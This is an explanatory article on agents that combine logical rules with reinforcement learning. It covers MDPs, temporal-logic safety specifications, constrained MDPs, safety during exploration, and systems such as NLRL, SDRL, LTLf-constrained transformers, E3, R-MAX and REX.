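# Agents that combine logical reasoning with reinforcement learning, and the conflict between exploration and safety

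## What do exploration, logical rules and safety mean for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In symbolic artificial intelligence, a designer writes facts, rules and goals in a formal language, and the program draws conclusions from them. Some agents learn from reward and also use explicit symbols to plan, to apply what they learned in one situation to another, or to stay within rules set by people. Safety rules can conflict with learning, because an agent finds out what an unfamiliar action does mainly by taking it, and a rule may forbid every action not yet known to be harmless.

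A delivery drone from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) can serve as the running example. The drone has to bring a parcel to its destination in a small city without hitting anything. The city is divided into a grid, with buildings in some of the cells, and a wind blows from the south-west.

### Learning from reward

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

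- a set of states $S$ (here, the cells of the grid);
- a set of actions $A$ (north, east, south, west);
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $r(s, a)$ for each step;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

If the drone flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability $p$, and the wind pushes it into the building at 5B with probability $1-p$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the drone reached 4A.

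A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, and it also determines how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$.

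Values of states are not quite enough to act on, because the agent has to compare actions. Many methods therefore estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of these estimates and corrects one entry after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

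The bracket holds the error in the old estimate, which is the reward that just arrived plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state, minus the old table entry. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of that error the agent corrects in one update. For example, if the old entry is 2, the reward is $r = -1$, the best entry in the next state is 4, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then the new estimate is $-1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 2.6$. The error is 0.6, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the entry moves to 2.3. The agent doesn't need to know $P$ to apply the formula, so the method suits an unknown environment. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network replaces it.

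The estimates only become accurate for actions that the agent has tried many times. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* points out that an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate (exploitation) will keep repeating one action and miss a better one whose estimate happens to be low. So the agent also has to explore. In the simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy choice, it picks a random action on a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps, say 5%, and the action with the highest estimate on the rest. Designers often start with a larger $\epsilon$ and shrink it as the agent learns. Another scheme, optimism in the face of uncertainty, gives every untried action a high initial estimate, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will try each one until its rewards bring the estimate down.

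The proof that Q-learning finds the optimal values holds only if the agent keeps updating the value of every action in every state. For the drone, that includes flying north from 4A.

### Rules, formulas and the automata that watch them

In a Q-table, cell 5B is a row of numbers like any other. A symbolic description has more structure because it is built from predicates, symbols for properties or relations that are true or false of particular objects. For example, on(a, b) is true when block a rests on block b. The drone's designer might use at(drone, cell), building(cell) and holding(drone, parcel). If-then rules connect predicates. One rule could say that if the drone is holding a parcel and is at a cell that is the parcel's address, it should release the parcel. The rule contains variables instead of names, so it covers every parcel and address, whereas an agent using a table would need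 separate experience of each. But to apply the rule, the agent needs a way to determine which predicates are true from camera images or other sensor readings. In a neuro-symbolic agent, which combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules of inference, the network often does this.

Rules of this kind apply to a single moment, but many safety requirements involve order and duration, which can be expressed in a formal language called linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL combines ordinary logical connectives, such as "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$), with operators that apply across the steps of a run: **G** for "always", **F** for "eventually", **X** for "at the next step" and **U** for "until". A variant of **U**, written **W** for "weak until", does not require the awaited event to ever happen.

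Suppose a control tower can send the drone a brief "hold" message and later a "clear" message. A rule about take-off might be:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\,\textit{hold} \rightarrow (\neg \textit{takeoff} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{clear})\,)$$

From left to right, **G** means "at every step of the run", *hold* $\rightarrow$ means "if a hold message arrives at that step, then", $\neg$*takeoff* means "the drone does not take off", **W** means "until, if ever", and *clear* means "the tower sends the clear message". Together, they mean that after a hold message the drone stays on the ground until the tower clears it, and stays there permanently if the tower never does.

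This formula is a safety specification, a rule that something bad never happens. Any breach of such a rule shows after finitely many steps, here at the moment the drone takes off during a hold. "The drone eventually delivers the parcel" is not a safety specification, because however long the parcel has been under way, it might still arrive. Writing **U** instead of **W** above would have added a requirement of this second kind, that clearance must eventually come. Adding a deadline turns such a requirement into a safety property. Könighofer and colleagues rightly class "reach the target within 30 minutes" as one, since at minute 31 it is clear whether the drone has broken it.

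Any breach can be detected after a finite number of steps, so a simple automaton can detect it. An automaton is a machine that moves between a few internal states in response to events. The hold rule needs three states: *open*, *held* and *broken*. This assumes, for simplicity, that at most one of the rule's three events occurs per step.

| Automaton is in | *hold* arrives | *clear* arrives | drone takes off |
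|---|---|---|---|
| *open* | go to *held* | stay | stay |
| *held* | stay | go to *open* | go to *broken* |
| *broken* | stay | stay | stay |

The run "hold, clear, take-off" ends in *open* and is fine. The run "hold, nothing, nothing, take-off" ends in *broken* at the fourth step.

The automaton adds memory. The hold message lasts a single step, so the drone's position does not show whether a hold is in force, and a policy based only on position cannot obey the rule unless it keeps the drone on the ground. Pairing each environment state with each automaton state produces a larger MDP, in which "on the pad, open" and "on the pad, held" are separate states. This restores the Markov property. In this product MDP, as Könighofer and colleagues explain, an elaborate temporal rule becomes a set of states that the agent must not enter.

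### Three meanings of "safe"

How strictly the agent must avoid the bad states is a separate decision. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list seven common formulations and complain that little has been written about how they relate. The coarser division in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is enough here. It distinguishes state-wise, probabilistic and expected quantities, which correspond to three everyday ideas.

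**A bad state is never reached.** A car must keep a minimum distance from the car in front at every moment, and a good average distance does not make up for one collision. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives this example along with the torque limit of a robot arm, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. The strictest version ignores probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that may always make the worst move. This can be too strict for the drone, which cannot rule out that another aircraft will fly erratically into its path. By this standard, there may be no safe way to make the delivery.

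**A bad state is reached with at most a stated probability.** A doctor choosing among treatments cannot promise that the patient will live, but can insist that the risk of death stay below some figure $\delta$. In symbols, over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\Pr\left(\text{some } s_t \text{ with } t \le T \text{ is unsafe}\right) \le \delta$$

The risk of an accident depends on the horizon $T$. If each step carries a 0.1% danger, the chance of at least one accident is 63% over 1,000 independent steps, and an accident is certain over an unlimited run. Könighofer and colleagues suggest taking the horizon from the task, for example from the mission length or battery life.

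**The expected total cost stays under a budget.** Here some of the bad thing is acceptable, provided there is not too much of it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery's charge until it reaches a charging station. The model for this is the constrained MDP (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. It adds to the MDP a second signal, a cost $c(s,a)$, and a budget $d$:

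$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all the runs that policy $\pi$ could produce. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses this form, partly for convenience, since the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward and the same algorithms can estimate both.

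Because a CMDP limits only the average, it can allow frequent failures. Suppose a car has a 40 kilowatt-hour battery and its route uses 30 on half of all days and 48 on the other half. The mean is 39, which is within the limit, but the car is stranded on half of all days. Limiting the average also means that the best policy may have to be random. If a fast road uses 2 units, a slow road uses none and the limit is 1, a driver who only wants speed does best by tossing a coin to choose the road. A stricter variant in Wachi and colleagues' list fits the battery better, because it requires the total to stay under the limit with probability 1, on every trip.

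A budget can nevertheless stand in for a probability, in one direction. Let the cost be 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, without discounting. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}(\text{number of unsafe steps})$$

so a budget of 0.01 guarantees a risk of at most 1%. The reverse fails. A policy that gets into trouble on one run in a hundred, but then stays in trouble for 50 steps, has a risk of 1% and an expected count of 0.5, fifty times over that budget. An agent under the budget would reject it, although it meets the probability limit exactly. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise insist that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent. When two methods both claim to be "safe", then, it is worth checking which of these guarantees each one offers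 before comparing their scores.

### Safe after training, or safe during it

Each of the three meanings can apply to the policy that the agent ends up with, or to everything the agent does while learning it. A final policy can be safe even if the training that produced it was not, as a standard classroom exercise called the cliff walk shows. An agent has to cross a grid from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs right along the edge. That path is safe as a final policy, because an agent that always takes its best action never steps sideways. It is unsafe during training, because the agent sometimes moves at random. With four directions and 5% random actions, each step beside the drop carries a 1 in 80 chance of a fall, or about 12% for a crossing with ten such steps. A related algorithm,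 Sarsa, includes the random steps in its value estimates and learns a longer path away from the edge. Sarsa collects more reward than Q-learning while the random steps continue, but less once they stop.

None of this matters much if the cliff is in a simulator, because the agent can fall ten thousand times and only the finished policy is used outside it. That policy's safety still depends on how closely the simulator resembles the world. But when a robot learns on real hardware, or a treatment policy learns on real patients, failures during learning cause harm. The theory behind ordinary reinforcement learning is of little help here, since, as Wachi and colleagues note, it usually assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which a crashed drone cannot do.

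Writing the constraint into the problem is not enough either. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) points out that an agent in an unknown CMDP cannot evaluate its constraints exactly. It can only estimate them from what it has seen so far, and it has no useful estimate for what it hasn't seen. The paper's algorithms therefore allow violations during learning and aim to keep their total small. Many practical methods are less strict. A common design, the primal-dual method, puts a weight on the cost signal and increases it whenever the agent exceeds its limit, so the correction comes only after a violation. In the simulations of *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a primal-dual learner broke its constraint significantly during training, while two methods that check the constraint at each update, constrained policy optimisation and the paper's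 own RL-SGF, stayed within it. With 400 sampled runs per update, RL-SGF recorded no violations. That is a good result, but it was measured by the estimated average cost of each successive policy, so individual runs could still have gone badly.

Exploration makes the stricter demand, no harm even while learning, hard to meet. Epsilon-greedy choice picks its random actions without regard to danger, and optimism favours whatever the agent knows least about. A drone that has only its reward signal can learn that flying north from 4A is dangerous only by doing it. To avoid that, it needs another source of knowledge: a model of the wind, a list of cells already found to be safe, or a shield, which blocks or replaces actions it classifies as unsafe before they reach the motors.

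## How have logical reasoning and reinforcement learning been combined?

Researchers have used symbols in four parts of a learning agent. Symbols can describe the states or make up the policy itself. A planner can use them to choose subgoals for the learner, and a temporal logic formula can serve as a constraint in the training objective. The choice matters a good deal for safety, because a rule in the training objective only influences what the agent learns, while a rule in the policy directly determines its actions. It also affects how much people must specify before the agent starts acting.

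Much of this work uses blocks world, a toy task in which an agent rearranges labelled blocks by moving one topmost block at a time. The number of possible arrangements grows very fast, from 73 with four blocks to almost 59 million with ten.

### Symbols as a description of the state

In a Q-table, nothing that an agent learns about four blocks carries over to five. Relational reinforcement learning describes each state by a list of facts instead. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, whose agent of 2001 learned logical rules for simple block tasks without knowing in advance what its actions would do. If block c sits on b, b sits on a, and a sits on the floor, the state is

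$$\{\textit{top}(c),\ \textit{on}(c,b),\ \textit{on}(b,a),\ \textit{on}(a,\textit{floor})\}$$

and an action is a fact of the same form, such as *move*(c, floor).

The 2001 agent begins with ordinary Q-learning. At each step, it stores an example containing the facts in the state, the action and the current estimate of the action's value (its Q-value). A program for learning logical rules then builds a decision tree from these examples. The questions at the tree's branches contain variables ("is there a block on top of X?"), and each leaf holds a Q-value. The tree replaces the Q-learning table, and the agent uses it to continue exploring.

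Q-values transfer badly, though, because they depend on the number of blocks. Suppose the only reward is 1 for completing a tower, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Stacking four scattered blocks takes three moves, so a good first move has a Q-value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Stacking seven takes six moves, so a good first move has a Q-value of $0.9^5 = 0.59$. A tree fitted to four blocks predicts the wrong Q-values for seven, even though the best action is of the same kind in both cases. The 2001 method therefore adds a second stage, which uses the Q-values to label each action as best or not best and learns a second tree that predicts only the label.

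Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, give a pair of rules that show what such an agent can carry from one problem to another. Their system learned the rules for the task of putting one particular block on another:

$$\textit{move}(X,Y) \leftarrow \textit{top}(X),\ \textit{on}(X,Z),\ \textit{isFloor}(Y)$$
$$\textit{move}(X,Y) \leftarrow \textit{top}(X),\ \textit{top}(Y),\ \textit{goal\_on}(X,Y)$$

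The arrow means "if". The system requires different variables to stand for different things, so Z in the first rule cannot be the floor, which means X must be sitting on another block. The first rule therefore moves blocks from their piles to the floor. The second puts X on Y once both are clear, if the goal is to have X on Y. Neither rule names a specific block, so both still work if the goal changes from "a on b" to "c on d", or if there are ten blocks.

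Jiang and Luo point out two weaknesses in these early systems. Most of them received ready-made helper predicates, such as one that counts the blocks, and symbolic learning scales poorly to complex tasks. Hazra and De Raedt add that purely symbolic search handles noisy data poorly.

### Symbols as the policy

Neural networks handle noise better than logic programs because gradient descent can adjust their weights a little at a time. A logical rule normally can't be adjusted this way, since it is either in the program or not. Jiang and Luo's system, Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL), avoids this problem by giving each fact about particular objects, such as *on*(a, b), a number between 0 and 1 that represents the confidence that it is true.

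The candidate rules come from templates. A template sets how many arguments the rule's conclusion takes, how many extra variables its conditions may use, and whether the conditions may include predicates the system invented. The system generates every rule that fits the template and gives each one a trainable weight. The weights of the candidates for one clause add up to 1.

To decide, the program starts from the facts of the current state and applies all the candidate rules at once, scaling each conclusion by the weight of its rule. It merges two conclusions about the same fact with the formula $a \oplus b = a + b - ab$, so two conclusions with confidence 0.5 give 0.75. It then repeats the step with the new facts included. After a few rounds, each action fact, such as *move*(a, b), has a confidence.

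The program still has to turn these confidences into probabilities. Let $l(a)$ be the confidence in action $a$, $\sigma$ the sum over all actions, and $|A|$ the number of actions. Then

$$P(a) = \begin{cases} l(a)/\sigma & \text{if } \sigma \ge 1 \\ l(a) + (1-\sigma)/|A| & \text{if } \sigma < 1 \end{cases}$$

The second line is meant to produce readable rules. If two actions have confidences of 0.2 and 0.02, dividing each by their sum would already give the first action a 91% probability, so training could stop with weak, muddled rules. The formula gives it only 59%, so the agent has to push the weight of a good rule towards 1 to exploit it.

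Training uses a policy gradient method, which raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Every step from the rule weights to the action probabilities is differentiable, so the method can calculate how much to change each weight. In most clauses, one candidate ends up with nearly all the weight, so a person can tell which one the agent learned.

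In the STACK task, the agent had to gather four scattered blocks into one column. It received 1 for finishing, lost 0.02 for each step before that, and had 50 steps. Its main rule, with weight 0.903, was

$$\textit{move}(X,Y) \leftarrow \textit{pred3}(Y),\ \textit{pred4}(X,Y)$$

The system invented the conditions *pred3* and *pred4* itself, and Jiang and Luo worked out their meaning from the other learned rules. *pred3*(Y) holds when Y is the top of a column at least two blocks high, and *pred4*(X, Y) holds when X is a single block on the floor with nothing on it. The policy therefore puts loose blocks on top of an existing column.

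The rule is readable, so its flaw is easy to find. When all the blocks are on the floor, no column exists and the rule does not apply, so the agent moves at random. STACK begins in that state. Of the 25 possible moves, 12 put one block on another, so the agent needs about two tries on average to make such a move. The wasted steps lower the return by roughly 0.02, which would explain most of the gap between the agent's average return of 0.910 and the best possible 0.940.

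Jiang and Luo trained NLRL and a small neural network on one starting arrangement per task and then changed the task without retraining. They also used a five-by-five version of the cliff walk, with a variant in which wind pushes the agent downwards 10% of the time. Some of the average returns were:

| Task | NLRL | Neural network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| STACK, 4 blocks (training) | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
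| STACK, 7 blocks | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| UNSTACK, 7 blocks | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.880 |
| Windy cliff, start at top right | 0.834 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| Windy cliff, 7 by 7 grid | 0.506 | −1.161 | 0.716 |

A return of −0.980 means that the agent never finished. The network failed on STACK even when the only change was swapping two blocks on the floor, which suggests that it had memorised one sequence of moves. But it was a weak baseline, with only 30 hidden units and training from a single starting position. The windy cliff is a fairer test, since the wind probably carried the network through more of the grid during training. There the network outperformed NLRL from all three new starting positions and failed only when the grid was made larger. The experiments therefore support the claim that rules with variables carry over to larger problems, but provide less evidence about whether those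 rules outperform a network trained on varied examples.

Jiang and Luo still supplied much of the system by hand. They chose the predicates and wrote both the code that turns a state into facts and the formula that turns confidences into action probabilities. They gave the agent *top*(X) because its rule language has no "not" and cannot express "nothing is on X". For the cliff walk, they also gave it the order of the numbers from 0 to 4. The templates for the invented predicates stayed the same in every task, but the templates for the actions varied, and Jiang and Luo recommend finding these by exhaustive search.

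Later systems rely more on neural networks. In Hazra and De Raedt's DERRL, a network generates the rules. For each action, it outputs the probability that each possible condition belongs in the rule, and the program samples a rule from these probabilities. If the sampled rule has two conditions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7 and both conditions are true, the rule's strength is $0.8 + 0.7 - 1 = 0.5$. If either is false, the strength is 0. The rules can be longer than NLRL's, whose templates allow only two conditions. Users can also state background facts as axioms. For example, if they state that "less than" is transitive, training penalises a rule that lists $X<Y$, $Y<Z$ and the redundant $X<Z$.

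NUDGE (Quentin Delfosse and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural agent, uses it to guide the search for candidate rules, and then trains the weights of those rules. The result is still a logical policy. BlendRL (Hikaru Shindo and colleagues, 2025) keeps a neural policy and a logical policy side by side and learns how much weight to give each in the current state. A video-game agent can, for example, use its network to react to an approaching enemy and its rules to decide where to go next. This helps when there are no good predicates for fast reactions, but reading the rules no longer reveals everything that determines the agent's behaviour.

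### A planner above the learner

All of these policies choose one action at a time. Many tasks divide naturally into stages, which a symbolic planner can work out before any learning begins. Researchers use options to connect these stages to individual actions. An option is a course of several actions that the agent chooses as one unit and follows until it ends. Each option specifies the states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. For the delivery drone, "fetch the parcel" could start anywhere in the city, follow a learned flight policy, and stop when *holding*(drone, parcel) becomes true.

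An agent can learn the value of an option $o$ almost as it learns the value of a single action. If the option runs for $k$ steps and collects discounted reward $R$ on the way from $s$ to $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

If "fetch the parcel" takes three steps at a reward of −1 each, the best option afterwards is worth 4, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then the discounted reward for those steps is $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -2.71$. The later value is discounted to $0.729 \times 4 = 2.92$, so the new estimate is about 0.21.

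Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), from 2019, puts a planner above learned options. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a planner, a controller and a meta-controller.

1. The designer writes an action schema for each high-level step, which states what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. "Deliver" requires *holding*(drone, parcel) and results in the parcel being at its address.
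2. The planner chains the schemas into a plan, such as fetching the parcel, crossing the river by the north route and delivering.
3. The controller, a neural network, learns an option for each step. It receives an extra, internal reward whenever the step's intended effect comes true, so it does not have to wait for the final delivery to learn anything.
4. The meta-controller measures how well each option performs and how much of the task's real reward it brings in. It uses these results to set the planner a new goal, and the planner looks for a better plan.

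If the wind keeps blowing the drone into a building on the north route, that route scores badly and the planner tries another one.

SDRL grew out of PEORL (2018), in which plans also guide the learner and the learned values shape later plans. DARLING (2016), by Matteo Leonetti, Luca Iocchi and Peter Stone, gives the agent more choice. It computes many reasonable plans up to a length limit, and the agent learns by trial and error, choosing only actions that appear in at least one of them.

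Hazra and De Raedt exclude planner-based agents from their comparisons, objecting that these agents rely on dynamics someone has defined in advance. The objection is partly valid, since whoever writes a schema must already know what the step does. A schema can still be much coarser than a full model of the environment. The drone's designer needs to know that delivering the parcel requires holding it, but not how the wind behaves between two buildings.

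That coarseness limits what the plan can do for safety. A plan specifies that the drone must cross the river, but not how. While the controller learns the option for crossing, it may try any flight path, including the one from 4A into the building. The planner reduces how often the agent tries pointless things, but it prevents a crash only if someone has written the danger into the schemas.

### Temporal formulas in the training objective

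A designer who can state the danger as a formula may prefer to put that formula directly into training. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded runs without acting in the environment during training. It uses two existing models, the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer. Both represent a run as a sequence of tokens for states, actions and rewards, and a neural network learns to predict each token from those before it. If the network learns only to continue recorded runs, nothing in this training makes it follow a rule that the recordings break.

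The rules are in LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic for runs that end. On a finite run, "eventually reach the goal" has a definite answer, because the agent has broken it if the run ends before the agent gets there. An automaton can therefore check goals as well as prohibitions. The test environment, ColourBomb, is a grid with walls, bombs and coloured goals, and the harder of the two formulas was

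$$\mathbf{G}(\neg\textit{bomb}) \wedge \mathbf{F}(\textit{goal})$$

which requires the agent never to step on a bomb and to reach a goal at some point.

An existing tool translates the formula into an automaton. During training, the model generates several complete runs, and a hand-written function determines which tokens correspond to *bomb* and which to *goal*. The method uses a soft automaton, which keeps a probability for each of its states, because gradient descent can't use the plain yes or no that an ordinary automaton would give for each run. If a run has a 10% chance of a bomb at each of three steps, the probability that it has not broken the rule falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.73. The sampling also has to be differentiable, so each generated token is a set of weights, with almost all the weight on one symbol.

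Let $\hat{P}$ be the average probability that a generated run satisfies the formula. The logic loss is $-\log \hat{P}$, which is 0.69 when $\hat{P}$ is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. Training minimises a mixture of this and the usual prediction loss:

$$L = \alpha\,(-\log \hat{P}) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{prediction}}$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the formula counts. (Here it has nothing to do with the step size in Q-learning.)

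With $\alpha = 0$, the Decision Transformer hit a bomb in every run, and values up to 0.4 changed nothing. At 0.6 it stopped hitting bombs but never reached a goal, and at 0.8 it avoided every bomb and always reached a goal. Its average return rose from −1.46 to −0.78. The Trajectory Transformer improved much less. Under the formula that only forbids bombs, the best setting cut the share of runs that ended on a bomb from 64.7% to 47.0%. The share of runs that satisfied the combined formula rose from 1.8% to 4.7%, while bomb hits stayed at about 65%. Ansarifard and colleagues call the difference between the two models surprising and don't explain it.

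The perfect scores come from one small grid and three training runs, and the model they improve on had failed completely. The sudden jump between settings also means that a designer would have to find the right $\alpha$ by testing. At 0.6, the agent is safe only because it does not complete its task. The loss scores runs that the model generates, so a model that represents the bombs in the wrong places can have a low loss and still walk into one.

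Ansarifard and colleagues see two advantages of their logic loss over shields. It needs no model of the environment, and it can use any LTLf formula, including one that requires the agent to reach a goal. But once training ends, nothing stops the network from breaking the rule, as the Trajectory Transformer did in almost half of its runs. The formula acts only as a preference, which training weighs against fitting the recorded data. Reward machines use an automaton in another way, making the reward depend on which of the automaton's states the agent has reached.

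### How the systems fit a common taxonomy

Acharya and colleagues sort the field by which component helps the other, using three classes from an earlier survey of neuro-symbolic systems. In *learning for reasoning*, a network does preparatory work, such as turning images into symbols, and the symbolic part chooses the action. In *reasoning for learning*, symbols guide or constrain a network, and the network chooses. In *learning-reasoning*, information flows both ways. Of the 22 systems they classify, twelve fall in the first class, nine in the second, and only one, SDRL, in the third.

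The LTLf method fits *reasoning for learning* easily, because the formula shapes the training and the trained network then selects actions without it. SDRL also belongs where the survey puts it, since the planner sends plans to the controller and gets performance scores back. DERRL and NUDGE are reasonable examples of *learning for reasoning*, because a network produces or selects the rules that determine the action.

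NLRL is harder to place because its rules choose the action, but no network supplies them with symbols. Its only network estimates values during training, and it mainly takes gradient descent from deep learning. The relational agent of 2001 has no neural part, so it falls outside the scheme. BlendRL has two policies that share each decision, which is not quite the back-and-forth of the third class. Some of the survey's own classifications are also loose. For example, it counts AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself, as *learning for reasoning* and lists a decision tree as its symbolic knowledge.

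For questions of safety, the larger trouble is that the classes say nothing about whether a rule binds the agent. A shield lets a network propose an action and lets symbols overrule it, so it could go into either of the first two classes. A logic loss and a shield can start from the same formula, yet only the shield can stop an action. Sorting the systems by where the symbols sit makes that difference visible, along with the work that each design leaves to people:

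| Where the symbols sit | Example | What people supply | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| State description | relational agent of 2001 | predicates, fixed background facts, often helper predicates | a tree of logical tests that ranks actions |
| Policy | NLRL | predicates, rule templates, code that turns states into facts | rule weights and the content of invented predicates |
| Planner | SDRL | action schemas, a test for when each effect has come true | options, and which plan brings the most reward |
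| Training objective | LTLf method | a formula, code that recognises its symbols, recorded runs, the value of $\alpha$ | a sequence model that tends to obey the formula |

Every row includes something that connects symbols to the environment. In NLRL and the LTLf experiments, hand-written code derived the symbols from exact grid positions or block arrangements, so the agents never had to act on a mistaken fact. Acharya and colleagues list symbol grounding, the problem of aligning symbols with what a network has learned, among the field's open challenges. They also note that experts usually write the logic by hand, which is slow and does not scale. A drone that has to judge from a camera whether *building*(5B) is true faces both problems. One response, the probabilistic logic shield, attaches a probability to each such fact instead of treating it as certain.

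## How can logic help an agent explore?

Random exploration rarely finds a reward that requires a long sequence of correct actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a chain of states that works like a combination lock. In each state, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead back to the start. The only reward is at the end of the chain. With four actions and ten states, a random attempt has about a one in a million chance ($1/4^{10}$) of reaching the reward.

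Less contrived tasks have the same problem. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) tested agents in a 50-by-50 maze with a reward of 1,000 in the corner opposite the start and 500 in two other corners. An epsilon-greedy agent that made 20% of its moves at random found the best corner in none of 20 runs, and one that made 40% at random found it in four. An agent that deliberately sought unfamiliar states found it in all 20.

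An agent that explores has to determine which situations are unfamiliar. Symbols help most with this, because the agent can use them to recognize a new situation as another instance of one it has already tried. It can also use them to divide a long task into stages or to rule out actions that would have no effect.

### Counting visits

An algorithm called E3, for "explicit explore or exploit", measures familiarity by counting. The agent records how often it has tried each action in each state. Once it has tried every action in a state at least $\zeta$ times, it treats the state as *known*, because the observed frequencies are now a fair estimate of the transition probabilities. It then chooses its actions as follows:

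1. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. In a known state, it makes a plan using a model in which everything unknown is a dead end with no reward. If the plan promises enough reward, the agent follows it.
3. Otherwise, it plans again with a model in which only the unknown gives any reward. This plan takes it towards something it has not tried enough.

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that the number of actions E3 needs to find a near-optimal policy is at most polynomial in the number of states. On the combination lock, this number therefore grows no faster than a power of the chain's length, while the number needed for random exploration grows exponentially.

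R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one model. In that model, any action the agent has not tried enough leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward, $R_{\max}$, at every step from then on. The agent always follows the best plan in this model. If that plan stays among known states, it must be close to optimal, since even the imaginary reward did not make leaving them worthwhile. Otherwise, the agent learns something new. This is the optimism in the face of uncertainty described earlier, which Brafman and Tennenholtz say had lacked a theoretical justification.

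The guarantee requires an enormous number of visits. For $N$ states, an allowed error of $\varepsilon$ and a planning horizon of $T$ steps, the proof of R-MAX asks the agent to try each action in each state more than

$$\left(\frac{4NT R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^3$$

times. With the 73 arrangements of four blocks, $T = 10$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 25 trillion tries per action. In practice, researchers set a much lower threshold by hand. Szita and Lőrincz's own algorithm has no threshold and updates its optimistic model after every visit. In a test with six slot machines, it collected about 10.0 million units of reward in 5,000 steps, compared with 2.8 million for R-MAX.

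None of this helps when there are too many states to visit even once. Ten blocks can be arranged in 58,941,091 ways, so an agent that saw a new arrangement every second would need almost two years to see them all. Most of that time would be wasted, because the agent can learn a good deal about putting block c on block d from putting a on b.

### Counting the contexts of rules

*Exploration in Relational Domains for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lang, Toussaint and Kersting, 2012) gives the example of a household robot exploring its new home. After the robot has opened one or two bathroom taps, it has little reason to test the rest. But if it counts visits to states, it treats every new tap as completely unfamiliar. Relational reinforcement learning agents could already transfer knowledge between objects, but Lang and colleagues point out that they mostly still explored by epsilon-greedy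 choice.

Their system, REX (short for "relational explorer"), keeps the decision procedure of E3 or R-MAX but changes what it counts. It first learns rules that predict the effects of actions. One rule for a simulated robot arm is:

$$\textit{grab}(X):\ \textit{on}(X,Y),\ \textit{ball}(X),\ \textit{cube}(Y) \;\rightarrow\; \begin{cases} 0.7: & \text{the robot holds } X \\ 0.2: & X \text{ falls onto the table} \\ 0.1: & \text{something else happens} \end{cases}$$

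The conditions before the arrow are the rule's context. The last outcome covers rare and messy events, such as knocking every other object off the table, so the system doesn't need a separate rule for each. To choose between sets of rules, the learner scores each set by adding up the log-probabilities it gives to the recorded outcomes and subtracting a penalty for each condition it contains. The learner would memorise every event if there were no penalty, and would treat everything as noise if the penalty were very large.

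The familiarity of an action is the number of past experiences that its rule explains. Lang and colleagues set the threshold for a known action at two. Once the robot has grabbed two balls off cubes, it treats grabbing any ball off any cube as known, however many objects are on the table.

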